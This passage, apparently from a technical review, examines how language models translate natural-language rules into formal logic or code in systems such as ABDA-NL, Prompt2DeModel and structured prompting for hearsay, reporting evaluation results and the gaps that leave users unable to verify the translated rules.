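| If a comment has quotation marks, then normally the rule about insults doesn't apply | Accepted, because the comment has none |

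The top two sound almost the same in English, and she might approve either. She would probably notice the mistake in the second when the engine reported a tie. The rule about quotation marks is more dangerous because it works on every example that has them. She could approve it and never see it fail unless she tried a quotation without quotation marks.

ABDA-NL partly protects people who can't read the formal version of a rule. Fixed templates turn the formal rule back into a sentence, so the sentence always has the same conditions and conclusion as the rule. But a language model writes the descriptions of new terms. If it describes a term as "quotes an insult" and a later user applies that term only to comments with quotation marks, the sentence will still look right to everyone.

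*Prompt2DeModel* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2024) provides less protection. It lets specialists who don't know machine learning describe a task and its constraints in English. For a network that compares sentences, one constraint is that if one sentence implies another, the second can't contradict the first. GPT-3.5 translates each constraint into standard logic, then into code for a framework that combines constraints with a trained neural network. A program checks the code and sends any errors back to the language model.

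The code was more reliable when the model first wrote the rules in standard logic. With three attempts at each of 14 tasks, 13 tasks had at least one version that ran without errors straight away, compared with four when the model wrote the code directly. But code that runs may still not do what the user intended. Users check the statements in standard logic and a diagram of the concepts, but not the code, which the researchers describe as "assuming perfect alignment between the two representations". If the translation from logic to code is wrong, a user can approve a correct statement and get a network with a different constraint. Users who can't read logic can't properly check the statement either.

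Five volunteers using the system took an average of 20 minutes to set up a task, while five others who wrote the code themselves from the documentation took an hour. This comparison doesn't show whether either group ended up with the constraints they wanted. In a separate test, two volunteers set up seven tasks. The system's diagram was right the first time for four of them, but one needed five rounds of corrections.

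### When the model misreads the case

Even with the right rules, a system needs facts to apply them to. In ABDA-NL, people supply the facts, but a system that handles hundreds of documents needs a language model to read them. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) tested such a system on hearsay, which American federal rules define as a statement made outside the court and introduced to prove that what it asserts is true.

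In one example, a police officer asked Martin whether he had punched James, and Martin smiled and nodded. The language model first identifies the statement (the nod), its content (that Martin punched James) and the disputed issue (whether he did). It then judges each condition in the definition of hearsay separately: whether the nod counts as a statement, whether Martin made it outside the court, and whether it was introduced to prove its content. A logic program combines these judgements and concludes that the nod is hearsay. If a lawyer had introduced the nod only to show that Martin was conscious, the last condition would fail and the nod would not be hearsay.

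The researchers used about 95 such cases. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1. "Paired conditions" means the model had to consider both a condition and its opposite, such as "in court" and "out of court".

| Method with o1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.714 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.875 | 0.683 | 0.767 |
| Separate conditions, no logic program | 0.760 | 0.927 | 0.835 |
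| Separate conditions and logic program | 0.679 | 0.927 | 0.784 |
| Paired conditions and logic program | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.929 |

The rise from 0.714 to 0.929 is large but unusual. Four of the six models did worse with paired conditions and the logic program than with a few examples. The other model that improved was o3-mini. Its reported F1 was 0.867, but the F1 calculated from its precision and recall is only 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the examples.

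In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 newer models and added two tasks. In these, the models had to decide whether a scientific abstract applies a certain method to a certain problem, and whether a statement about who can join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Using separate conditions with a rule engine raised the average F1 across all three tasks from 75.2% to 79.8%. Pairing the conditions, which had helped o1 so much, lowered it to 74.8%.

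The engine made very little difference on hearsay. Average F1 was 75.9% when the engine drew the conclusion and 75.2% when the language model drew it from the same conditions. The hard part is interpreting the case, as it was with the workplace conduct policy that Nair and colleagues tested. For hearsay, that means judging why someone introduced a statement.

On the clinical trials, the engine seemed to help far more, with an F1 of 74.5% compared with 54.6% without it. But the engine had almost nothing to infer, because the decisive condition was whether the statement followed from the criteria. That is the whole question, and the language model had already answered it. The most likely explanation for the gain is that the models often changed a correct judgement to a wrong one when they gave the final verdict in a separate step, while the engine passed the judgement on unchanged.

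Computer scientists wrote the legal definitions for the original hearsay test, so it shows little about how well lawyers could write their own. A lawyer could still find the source of a wrong verdict by checking the conditions, because they are exactly what the engine used. The rules that researchers extracted from KBANN's trained networks only approximated what a network did. The system also records the language model's written explanation for each condition, such as why the nod counts as a statement, but these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its judgement.
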